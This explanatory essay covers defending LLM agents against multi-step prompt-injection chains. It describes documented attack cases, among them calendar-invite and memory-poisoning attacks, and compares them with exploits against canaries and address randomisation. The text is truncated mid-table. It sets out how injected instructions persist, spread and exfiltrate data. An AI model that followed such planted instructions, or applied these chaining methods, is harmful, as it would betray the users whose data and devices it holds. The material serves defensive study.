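# Defence in depth against multi-step exploit chains in LLM agents with tool access

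## How an attack on an agent becomes a chain

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Its tools may open files, run shell commands, send mail or fetch web pages, and much of the text they return comes from strangers. An outsider who can get text in front of the agent therefore has some chance of steering it. Doing this once rarely causes much damage by itself. Serious attacks combine several weaknesses into an exploit chain, which is a sequence of individually insufficient steps that together reach the attacker's goal.

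The usual response in computer security is defence in depth, which means layering several protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much this helps an agent depends largely on what a failed attack leaves behind and how often the attacker can try again.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and all agents share its basic design. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens (numbered fragments of text) and generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it is a tool call, the harness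 runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls.

Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, so an attacker has to get text in only once per conversation. A web page that the agent fetched in its third step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space.

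The harness also gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its text should have. In Codex, the roles from highest to lowest priority are system, developer, user and assistant, while tool output arrives as a separate kind of item. The roles reach the model as labels in the same stream of text as everything else, and the model has to learn to prioritise messages accordingly.

### Why a model follows planted text

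SQL injection is a similar-looking problem in databases. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. The cure is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database engine separately, so that the engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as part of its instructions.

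In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the term for a privileged program that an outsider induces to use its privileges for them. He doubts that anyone can fully repair this flaw in a model, though programmers can repair it in an ordinary program.

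Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer evidence that the mechanism is role confusion, in which a model represents text that sounds like a user as user text, whatever its tag. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags of different roles and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify each token's tag from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probe on real user messages wrapped in tool tags, where an injected command would appear. The probe assigned an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent to user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20 per cent to tool output.

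The probe's readings also predicted what agents did. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages under 212 different framings, telling the agent to upload a private file, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70 per cent of those where it registered most. The probes cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the largest commercial systems.

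Not every planted sentence works. In another test by the same group, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, where the figure was 26 per cent. When the group added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have memorised familiar attacks and do not really keep track of who is speaking. That may not be true of every model, but either way, training lowers the rate at which injections work, and unfamiliar phrasing can raise it again.

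### The promptware kill chain

An attacker who has got an instruction into the prompt still has to achieve something with it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides what follows into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chains" that security analysts use for conventional intrusions. Promptware is their word for a prompt that behaves like malware, using the application's own permissions to do harm. They base the scheme on 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The right-hand column below is a tally from their list.

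| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted instructions enter the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its trained refusals or the limits in its system prompt ("jailbreaking") | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to work out which files, tools and accounts are within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in stored documents or in the agent's long-term memory | 17 |
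| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching fresh instructions from a place the attacker controls | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The harm itself, such as data theft, a payment or the running of hostile code | 36 |

Attackers may skip or merge stages. Reconnaissance is unnecessary when the attacker already knows which application will receive the text, and this is probably why it appears only once. Some stages depend on others. Command and control needs both persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet.

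In one of the cases that Brodt and colleagues work through, no single step would have been worth much to the attacker. Researchers put instructions into the title of a Google Calendar invitation, and Google's assistant read them when the user asked about upcoming meetings (initial access). The instructions got the model to take on a new role, opening links (privilege escalation). They stayed in the calendar, where any later question about meetings could bring them up again (persistence). The researchers also instructed the assistant to wait until the user typed an ordinary thank-you and then open the Zoom application on the same device (lateral movement), which streamed video of the user to the attacker (action on objective).

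The listed attacks have grown longer over the period. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the twelve from 2024 and fifteen of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. None had more than five. (That makes 22 cases with at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and its introduction "at least fifteen".) The trend needs careful interpretation. The list consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations against commercial products, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Agents also gained memory and more powerful tools over the same three years, which made additional stages such as memory poisoning possible.

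Counting stages is a reasonable way to describe an attack but a poor way to estimate its difficulty, because the attacker may not have had to overcome each stage separately. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that counts as a four-stage case, the same email provided both initial access and persistence, because it stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it.

The paper's main advice is to assume that initial access will succeed and to break the chain at a later stage. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter article for the policy site Lawfare: current LLM technology offers no fix for prompt injection. An application that outsiders can inject text into carries less risk if it has no lasting memory, no route to other systems and no high-impact tools than if it permits all seven stages.

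The advice is sound, but defenders who follow it must rely on the part of the chain that researchers have studied least. Brodt and colleagues found no defences against reconnaissance, and only three each against command and control and lateral movement. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, shows a similar imbalance. Of those papers, 66 per cent concern weaknesses in how the model takes in text, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking, while only 4.7 per cent concern what an agent does with its tools, including tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

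### Read and write primitives

Stages describe the course of an attack, but what the attacker can already do is a better guide to how hard the next step will be. Security researchers call such a capability a primitive. Azad (2020), in a survey of attacks on the iPhone's kernel (the core of its operating system) for Google's Project Zero, defines it as "a capability granted during an exploit that is reasonably generic". He uses "technique" to mean a reusable way of turning one primitive into another, usually more useful one.

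His survey shows how little an attacker may need to start. A flaw in iOS 10 let an attacker read and overwrite 240 bytes beyond the end of one object in memory. By reading those bytes, the attacker learned where certain structures were. Overwriting the bytes redirected a call inside the kernel, which let the attacker read and write kernel memory at will. The 240 bytes were enough because the attacker could repeat and control the access, though Apple could have regarded them as a minor leak.

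The same vocabulary applies to agents. A read primitive is a repeatable ability to read something the attacker should not be able to reach, and a write primitive is a repeatable ability to change it. Either is partial when limited in place, size, format or timing.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example of a read primitive. An unknown sender's email contains hidden instructions, and the user's mail agent follows them, collecting sensitive messages and forwarding them to the sender. If the trick works more than once, the attacker can read the mailbox at will. If the agent searches only the past week's mail, or shortens what it forwards, the attacker has a partial read primitive.

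Brodt and colleagues describe a case that illustrates a write primitive. In October 2024 a researcher showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save an entry in its long-term memory, which the application then loaded into every new conversation. The attacker could write only text, and only to that memory. This was enough for lasting remote control, because the stored text was an instruction to keep fetching new instructions from a public page that the attacker could edit.

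To use the read primitive, an attacker needs an agent that takes in untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum's brief discusses a rule that no agent should have all three properties. The write primitive requires only that the agent takes in untrusted text and can store something, so an agent that cannot send anything out may still save a poisoned memory and act on it later.

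### Three kinds of defence

Some defences make an attack rarer, slower or more expensive without ruling it out. They include classifiers that look for injected instructions, training against known attacks, and markers around untrusted text. David C groups such measures under the heading "Make it harder" and warns against any product whose makers claim that it stops prompt injection.

A hard barrier is a rule, enforced by code or hardware, that blocks a class of actions regardless of what the model has been persuaded to do. For example, if the operating system blocks all network connections from the agent's process, an injected command to upload a file through that process fails. The Frontier Model Forum calls these controls deterministic, as opposed to probabilistic, and recommends placing them outside the agent's reasoning loop.

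A hard barrier stops only what its rule covers. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. External tools that the user connects have to enforce their own limits, so the sandbox does not constrain an attacker who reaches one of them. Hard barriers also make an application less useful. Brodt and colleagues compared some twenty classes of defence and concluded that every one they rated as true prevention significantly restricted what the application could do.

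A canary is a planted secret value whose change, loss or disclosure signals an attack. For example, a company might add an invented customer with a unique account number to its database. No legitimate message should contain that number, so its appearance in outgoing mail reveals a theft. Brodt and colleagues class canary tokens as remediation because the signal comes after the attacker has reached the data. A canary protects data only if a person or program acts on the signal in time.

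### The arithmetic of a chain

The case for layering cost-raising defences rests on a simple product. If an attack consists of steps that succeed independently of one another, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Take an invented chain of four steps, each with an even chance of success:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

A single run thus succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time, although no individual layer stops more than half of what reaches it.

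Repeated attempts remove much of this protection. Each run fails with probability 0.9375, so 20 independent runs all fail with probability 0.9375²⁰, or about 0.28. An attacker who can try 20 times therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The runs can hit different targets if the attacker does not mind who the victim is, since one poisoned web page can reach every agent that reads it.

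Real success rates for a single attempt are lower than these invented ones, at least for strong models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3 per cent (8,648) succeeded. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and an 83 per cent chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 200 attempts, the chance against Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 63 per cent.

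Suppose the attacker counts attempts at single steps instead of whole runs, and a failure at any step still sends the attack back to the first. Every run includes one attempt at the first step. Half of the runs reach the second step, a quarter reach the third and an eighth reach the fourth, which makes an average of 1.875 step attempts per run. One run in 16 succeeds, so the attacker needs 16 runs on average, or 16 × 1.875 = 30 step attempts.

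An attacker who can keep each completed step needs far fewer attempts, an average of two per step and eight for four steps.

Saving even a little progress greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the attacker can save only once, after the second step, the average is 12 attempts. The reduction is larger when the individual defences are better. With a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, a chain that restarts after every failure takes 11,110 step attempts on average, one with a single save at the midpoint takes 220, and one that keeps every step takes 40. The 11,110 figure makes a stack of imperfect defences look strong, but it applies only if every failure sends the attacker back to the start.

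A write primitive lets an attacker save progress, because once an instruction is in an agent's memory, the attacker no longer has to repeat the step that put it there. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text in a mailbox or shared document, which comes back only when a query happens to retrieve it, from more persistent text in the agent's long-term memory, which comes back in every conversation. A read primitive can raise the next attempt's chance of success by showing the attacker which step failed or what input the next layer expects.

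The calculation assumes that runs are independent of each other and that steps are too, but real attacks often violate these assumptions. An average success rate of 6.25 per cent could also mean that one attack text in sixteen always works and the other fifteen never do. Repeating the same text 20 times would then succeed 6.25 per cent of the time, not 72, and the attacker would do better to vary the text. Dependence between steps can instead help the attacker. If the same style of writing works against both the model and the classifier that guards it, multiplying their miss rates greatly underestimates the chance that an attack gets past both.

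The arithmetic also assumes that retries take no time or effort. Sending another email takes almost none, but for other retries the attacker must wait for the victim to ask the right question or open the right document. Repeated attempts can still succeed. In the 2024 case of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, the attempt that took about $47,000 was the 482nd, according to a source that Brodt and colleagues cite.

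Finally, the calculation leaves out detection. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack in its early stages. Suppose that each failed run of the four-step chain has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the attacker through a canary or a log entry, and that the defender then shuts the attacker out permanently. Each run now succeeds with probability 0.0625 and exposes the attacker with probability 0.09375. An attacker who keeps trying indefinitely, and would otherwise be certain to succeed eventually, succeeds only 40 per cent of the time (0.0625 ÷ 0.15625). That result depends heavily on the lockout being permanent. An attacker who can return under a new email address loses only one run and perhaps some saved progress.

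## Randomised addresses and stack canaries in ordinary software

Defences that rely on a secret are much older than LLM agents, and researchers have measured some of them precisely. The best-studied ones protect ordinary programs against memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites memory it should not reach. These defences leave the flaw in the program but make it harder to exploit, because the attacker has to guess a random number. The number of guesses needed depends on the size of the secret and, even more, on what the attacker learns from a failed guess.

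### How a buffer overflow takes over a program

A program written in C stores each piece of input in a buffer, which is a block of memory of fixed size. The language does not check that the input fits. If the programmer's code does not check either, the excess bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow. Many buffers lie on the stack, where a program keeps short-term data. The stack also holds return addresses, the locations in the code where the processor continues when a function ends. An attacker can supply an input long enough to replace a return address with one they have chosen.

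In a code injection attack, the input contains machine code and the new return address points to it. In a code reuse attack, the new address points to code the program has already loaded, such as a library function that runs commands. In both attacks, the overflow is a partial write primitive because it overwrites only the memory just beyond the buffer.

### Canaries, random addresses and encoded instructions

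A stack canary is a random value that sits between a buffer and the return address. *StackGuard* (1998), by Cowan, Pu and colleagues, describes a compiler extension that adds canaries to programs automatically. The program picks the value when it starts, and each protected function places a copy on the stack and checks it before returning. An overflow that runs through to the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check fails unless the attacker has written the right value. If the check fails, the program stops before using the altered address.

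Newsham (1997) objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that StackGuard protects only the return address. An overflow can still change neighbouring variables or data in other areas of memory. Cowan (1997) replied that StackGuard was an interim measure while vendors kept shipping faulty code, and that it is "really hard to brute-force a guess at the canary value".

With address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system loads a program's parts at random positions each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite a return address does not know what to write there. A wrong address usually crashes the program. PaX, an early version for Linux, divided a program's memory into three areas and shifted each by its own random offset, so distances within an area stayed the same. On 32-bit Intel processors, the offsets had 16 bits of randomness for the program's own code and data,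 16 for its libraries and 24 for the stack.

Instruction set randomisation (ISR) encodes a program's instructions with a secret key and decodes each one just before the processor runs it. The simplest versions use XOR, which combines each bit of the instruction with a bit of the key and restores the original when applied again with the same key. Injected code was never encoded, so decoding turns it into nonsense and the program usually crashes.

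ISR does not stop code reuse, because the reused instructions already have the right encoding. Sullivan, Arias and colleagues (2017), in *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption*, give this as one reason why ISR lost its appeal. The other is data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. It made code injection less practical, so attackers turned to code reuse. ISR is still worth studying because researchers have measured in detail how its key can be broken.

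### The chance of guessing a secret

Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017) use a method from cryptography in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* to work out what such a secret guarantees. They treat the defence as a game in which the computer draws an n-bit secret from 2ⁿ equally likely values. The attacker knows the program and its flaw, sends inputs, and sees either a reply or a crash. The attacker wins by finding an input that writes outside its buffer without causing a crash. In an ideal program every such input causes a crash, so nobody can win. A defence is effective if the attacker's chance of winning shrinks exponentially as n grows.

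An attacker who makes a single guess at the whole value of a canary with n random bits succeeds with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, and possibly lower because the attacker also needs a usable return address. For N guesses, the probability depends on whether the canary changes between them.

If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each value that fails. The right value is equally likely to be anywhere on the attacker's list, so the chance of reaching it within N guesses is:

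N / 2ⁿ

If the program redraws the secret after each guess, earlier failures rule nothing out. Each guess fails with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ

Both formulas follow from the analysis in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004). An attacker who makes 65,536 guesses at a 16-bit secret is certain to find it if it stays fixed, and has a 63 per cent chance if the program keeps redrawing it. On average, the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses for a fixed secret and 65,536 for a redrawn one. Redrawing therefore only doubles the attacker's work, the same as adding one bit to the secret.

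Ochoa and colleagues give upper bounds of N/2ⁿ for a redrawn secret and N/(2ⁿ − N) for a fixed one, instead of these exact probabilities. The bounds are close to the exact figures while N is small. But when the attacker has tried half of all possible values, the bound for a fixed secret reaches 1, while the true probability is one half.

Shacham and colleagues tested the fixed case on the Apache web server, running on 32-bit Linux with PaX. They added an overflow modelled on one in an Oracle module. Because PaX also blocked injected code, they reused code from a standard library, which meant they needed to find only the 16-bit offset of the library area. Each request contained a guess at the address of a function that pauses the program. The connection closed at once after a wrong guess and hung for 16 seconds after a right one. They could then calculate where every other function in the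 library was. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810.

A larger secret would have stopped this attack. Shacham and colleagues estimated that 64-bit machines, which are now standard, have at least 40 address bits available for randomisation. At the speed of their experiment, finding a 40-bit offset would take about 115 years on average.

### Guessing a canary one byte at a time

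That estimate applies only if the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once, which is often not the case with a canary. The attacker can choose the length of the overflow so that it overwrites only the canary's first byte. If the new byte matches the old one, the program carries on. Otherwise it crashes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 256 requests to find the first byte. The attacker then writes that byte correctly each time and guesses the second in the same way.

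An attacker who can test a fixed 32-bit canary one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Guessing the whole value at once could take 2³² attempts, or about 4.3 billion. Cowan's remark about brute force is therefore right about guessing the whole value, but not about a fixed canary that an attacker can test in parts.

The table shows the average number of guesses needed for secrets of three lengths. The last column applies when the attacker can test each byte separately.

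| Length of secret | Fixed, guessed whole | Redrawn after every guess | Fixed, tested byte by byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 65,536 | 257 |
| 32 bits | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion | 514 |
| 64 bits | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1,028 |

Doubling the length of a secret roughly squares the work of guessing it all at once, but only doubles the work of guessing it one byte at a time.

Guessing a 32-bit canary one byte at a time is a chain of four steps in which the attacker keeps every completed step. Choosing a new random canary after each wrong guess removes that progress, because correct bytes from the old canary don't help in guessing the new one. The average number of guesses rises from 514 to 4.3 billion, about eight million times as many. It only doubles for an attacker who already had to guess the whole value at once.

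### Why restarting helps the attacker

Even 514 guesses mean about 500 crashes, but many network services are built to survive them. Apache's parent process forks, or copies itself, to handle incoming connections. Each copy inherits the parent's memory, including its canary and the positions of its libraries. When a bad request crashes one copy, the parent makes another with the same secrets, so the attacker can guess again. Other users may notice nothing. A server that runs as a single process and starts from scratch after a crash generates new secrets each time.

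*Hacking Blind* (2016), a blog summary of research on such attacks, describes this as a choice between security and availability. The choice is rarely that stark, since a service can restart with a fresh secret and remain available. But if every crash forces the whole server to restart, an attacker who cannot break in can still keep it offline by repeatedly crashing a single thread.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that watching for crashes and responding to them would work. A monitor that shuts the service down gives the attacker an easy way to take it offline, and an administrator who receives an alert may need longer than 216 seconds to understand it. If the monitor reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker making nine guesses a minute would still find a 16-bit offset in about two and a half days on average, and a 32-bit canary tested byte by byte in about an hour. Blocking the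 sender's address fails against an attacker who controls thousands of machines and uses each one once.

Their argument is strongest for small secrets. If the attacker has to guess 40 bits or more and has no shortcut, even a defender who responds slowly has plenty of time.

### How the key of an encoded program leaks

Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005), in *Where's the FEEB?*, used the same approach against ISR. A 32-bit key is too long to guess all at once over a network, but some useful instructions on Intel's x86 processors are only one byte long. Their attack injects such an instruction encoded with each possible value of one key byte. The server usually crashes if the value is wrong, but still sends its reply if the value is right, because the instruction decodes properly. When the encoding uses XOR, the attacker can calculate the key byte from the encoded and decoded forms of the instruction.

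If the program repeats a 32-bit key throughout its code, the basic attack needs at most 1,024 attempts, the same as for the canary. This attack works only if the server replies before the damaged stack causes a crash. A slower version, which depends on a two-byte instruction, applies to more flaws and needs up to 66,048 attempts. Neither figure includes the few extra requests needed to sort out false signals.

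With the one-byte instruction, nearly half of the guesses that looked right were wrong, because a wrong key byte can turn the injected byte into some other harmless instruction. Sovarel and colleagues ruled out these false positives with further test requests, which slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

RISE, another version of ISR, used a key as long as the program. Sovarel and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only about 100 bytes of it, enough to run a tiny program that loads the rest of the attack in small pieces. Their slower method obtained 100 key bytes in 8,636 attempts on average, or just over six minutes. After the first dozen bytes, each byte took fewer than 24 attempts, because regularities in the x86 instruction set let one attempt rule out many values.

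The test conditions favoured the attack. Sovarel and colleagues wrote a small server with a deliberate overflow, switched off address randomisation and modified RISE so that forked processes shared one key. In the original RISE, each forked process generated its own key bytes for memory the parent had not yet used, including the place where the injected code would go. An attacker could therefore not carry a correct guess from one process to the next, so the unmodified version was not vulnerable to this attack.

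### What reading adds to writing

An overflow lets an attacker write to memory without reading anything back. Address randomisation relies on this limit, because the attacker can replace the return address but does not know which value would be useful. A person or an AI model writing an exploit against an operating system kernel that randomises its addresses faces the same problem.

An attacker can defeat address randomisation with a very small read primitive. Suppose one function lies 5,000 bytes from the start of a library and another lies 90,000 bytes from it. The attacker knows both distances from a copy of the library. If an error message discloses that the first function is at address 1,705,000, the library must start at 1,700,000 and the second function must be at 1,790,000. One leaked address lets the attacker locate everything in the same memory area, because randomisation has moved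 all of it by the same amount. Shacham and colleagues cite a 2002 demonstration in which a flaw in how a program formats text disclosed such an address under PaX.

Even a partial leak helps an attacker. Ochoa and colleagues account for this by subtracting the leaked bits from the length of the secret. If an attacker learns 24 bits of a 40-bit offset, 16 remain, and the estimate above falls from 115 years back to 216 seconds.

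An attacker who has no leak of the canary or the randomised addresses may be able to create one by overwriting memory and observing whether the server crashes. Each request reveals one bit of information about the server's memory. If the server restarts with the same secrets after a crash, the attacker can guess them one byte at a time, using a blind write primitive to read memory slowly.

*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated an attack on services that restart after a crash, using a stack overflow and no copy of the program or its source code. Code reuse normally depends on knowing where useful fragments of code lie in a particular version of a program. This attack finds the fragments remotely, by probing, until it has enough of them to make the server perform a "write" operation that sends the program's own code over the network to the attacker. The attacker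 can then study the code directly, so its secrecy no longer protects the server.

### Combining several secrets

Most operating systems use canaries and address randomisation together. If the attacker has to guess both in the same request, the probabilities multiply. Ochoa and colleagues calculated upper limits on the chance of success for an attacker whom the defender blocks after 2²⁵ (about 34 million) requests. At their assumed rate of one request per millisecond, this takes about nine hours, although the paper says nine days. On a 64-bit machine, the limit for address randomisation combined with a canary is about 2⁻⁸⁷.

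Adding a second protection does not always help. PointGuard encodes the addresses that a program stores in memory, so an attacker has to guess a value that decodes to a valid address. Address randomisation also makes the attacker guess a valid address. Ochoa and colleagues concluded that the two together are no stronger than either alone, and that the attacker's chance of success is at most 2⁻²³ on a 64-bit machine.

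Even for a canary and a random address, multiplying can greatly overstate the protection, because it assumes that no request tests one secret without the other. An attacker who stops writing at the end of the canary can find that value first and then the address, so the numbers of guesses add up instead of multiplying. In an example from Shacham and colleagues, finding two of PaX's offsets, 16 and 24 bits long, means searching 40 bits if they are guessed together but about 25 if they are guessed one after the other. A leak can do even more damage, because the canary and the return address lie close together on the stack and one read may disclose both.

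### Four conditions for a secret to hold

According to Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, a defender relying on this kind of defence would have to prove that the attack depends on guessing the secret, and that the secret remains hard to guess even after the attacker has studied and probed the program. In practice, the attacks above suggest four conditions.

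The secret needs enough entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Its length can overstate how hard it is to guess, because more than one value may work for the attacker. Ochoa and colleagues assume that a large program contains about 65,536 useful addresses. If these are scattered randomly among 2³² possible addresses, each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting one, the same as for a 16-bit secret with a single right answer.

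The defence works only if the program never leaks the secret, or enough of it for an attacker to guess the rest. This is hard to guarantee in a program that already has one memory flaw and may have others. Ochoa and colleagues propose running two copies of the program with different secrets and releasing an answer only if both copies agree. An input that has to match one secret exactly will crash the other copy, so in theory even an attacker who knows both secrets cannot succeed. However, the defender has to run everything twice and ensure that an attack on one copy cannot disable the comparison.

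The attacker must not be able to test the secret in parts. Making the secret longer does not fix this, as the 64-bit canary shows. For instruction set randomisation (ISR), Sovarel and colleagues suggest a modern block cipher, which mixes all the bits of the key into every block so that one known byte reveals nothing useful. They warn that decoding every instruction this way may be too slow. Processors whose instructions are all at least 32 bits long avoid the problem because the attacker has no one-byte instruction to try.

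The program should draw a new secret after each failure. Attackers then gain almost nothing from guessing the secret one part at a time, and a leaked value is useful only until the next failure. This does not make up for low entropy or stop an attacker who reads the secret and uses it before anything fails.

A defence can meet all four conditions and still fail if the attack does not need the secret. An overflow that changes only a neighbouring variable leaves the canary intact, and an attacker who reuses the program's existing code does not need the ISR key. Random separators around untrusted text in a prompt could have the same weakness, since a model may follow an instruction inside them even if the attacker never guesses the separator.

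## Random separators and keyed encodings around untrusted text

An agent's prompt mixes its developer's instructions with untrusted text from outside sources. Many developers therefore put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. For instance, if the prompt encloses untrusted text in curly brackets, the attacker can include a closing bracket, and whatever follows it will look as though it came from the developer.

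Several defences try to prevent this with markers that an outsider cannot predict. As with canaries and keys in ordinary software, the protection is weaker if the markers are easier to guess. But it also depends on how the model reacts to an instruction when the markers around it are intact, which has no counterpart in ordinary software.

### Spotlighting

Keegan Hines and colleagues introduced Spotlighting in 2024 as a group of three techniques. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so an attacker cannot escape by inserting a fake end marker. Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as Base64. In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model to treat the marked text only as data.

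Encoding untrusted text separates it most clearly from trusted text, but the model has to decode it first, and a weaker model may make mistakes. Even when the model decodes the text correctly, it still reads any instructions the text contains. Base64 also has no key, so it marks the text as untrusted without preventing anyone from decoding it.

### How Polymorphic Prompt Assembling builds a prompt

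Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) is a form of delimiting that picks the markers at random for each request. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) present it as a six-line algorithm that takes a list of separator pairs, a list of system prompt templates and the user's input.

1. The program picks a separator pair at random. Each pair has a begin marker and an end marker.
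2. It joins the begin marker, the input and the end marker into one string.
3. It picks a system prompt template at random. Each template has blanks where the markers go.
4. It fills the blanks with the pair from line 1, so that the instructions tell the model exactly where the untrusted text begins and ends.
5. It places the wrapped input after the completed instructions.
6. It returns the finished prompt, ready for the model.

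In their example, the agent's task is to summarise whatever the user provides. The input is a text about making hamburgers that ends with an instruction to describe a salad instead. If the defence works, the model summarises the text and ignores the instruction.

None of the six lines checks whether the input already contains a marker. An attacker who knows the list could put many end markers into one input to make many guesses at once. The program could prevent this by searching the input for the chosen pair before line 2 and drawing another pair if it finds a match.

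### What a pool of 84 separators achieves

Wang and colleagues designed 100 pairs of separators and tested them against variants of 20 strong attacks. They kept 20 pairs that attacks broke less than 20 per cent of the time. A language model then produced variations of these, and further rounds of testing left 84 pairs that each failed at most 10 per cent of the time, with an average failure rate of no more than 5 per cent. Separators of ten or more characters with explicit words such as BEGIN worked best. Those made of emoji always failed at least 10 per cent of the time.

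In these failures the attacker had not guessed the pair. The model simply followed an instruction that was still inside its markers. Wang and colleagues combine this risk with the risk of a correct guess, for an attacker who knows the whole list:

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

Here n is the number of pairs and p is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. The formula assumes one guess per attempt and that a correct guess always succeeds. With 84 pairs and p at 5 per cent, the overall chance of success is about 6.1 per cent. Unlimited pairs would reduce it only to 5 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work despite a wrong guess.

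The wording of the system prompt made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues tried five wordings on an agent based on GPT-3.5, with the same list of separators each time. About 21 per cent of attacks succeeded with the best wording, and 95 per cent (312 of 330) with the worst. All five wordings told the model where the untrusted text was. Choosing templates at random, as line 3 does, can therefore weaken the defence unless every template on the list is good.

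In the main test, Wang and colleagues used the best wording and separators and ran 1,200 attack texts five times each, for 6,000 attempts per model. The attack success rate was 1.8 per cent on GPT-3.5, 1.9 per cent on GPT-4, 4.3 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. On Llama, texts that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The agent only summarised text, and the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving that for future work.

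### A fresh pair for every request

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) argue in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* that a fixed pool of separators remains exposed after a leak, because an attacker who has seen one separator can use it against later requests. In one of their runs of 100 requests, the program reused separator pairs 46 times, and one pair came up eight times.

With this pool, an attacker learns little from a leak. The list is public, so anyone can download all 84 pairs, and each pair matches only one request in 84 on average. The argument is stronger for a developer who keeps a private list.

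They generate a new pair of markers for each request. The program takes the current time in nanoseconds, a session identifier and a 16-byte nonce (a random value used only once). It puts the word BEGIN in front of these and applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit value that looks random. The first 24 hexadecimal characters of the result, or 96 bits, go into the begin marker. The program repeats this with the word END for the end marker. An outsider has a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of guessing a given marker in one attempt.

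The markers' secrecy comes mainly from the nonce, since SHA-256 is public and has no key. Anyone who can read the time, session and nonce in a log can calculate both markers. For real use, Dorzhiev and Liu recommend HMAC-SHA256, which also needs a secret key stored on the server. They did not test it, and they note that it would not affect the attacks in their evaluation.

They compared the fixed pool with fresh pairs on Llama-3.3-70B, using 16 fixed texts. The table gives the number of successful attacks for the nine texts that succeeded or made the model disclose a separator.

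| Attack text | Attempts per version | Successes, fixed pool | Successes, fresh pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling with a claim of urgency | 100 | 88 | 38 |
| Manipulation of the context to override the task | 100 | 9 | 0 |
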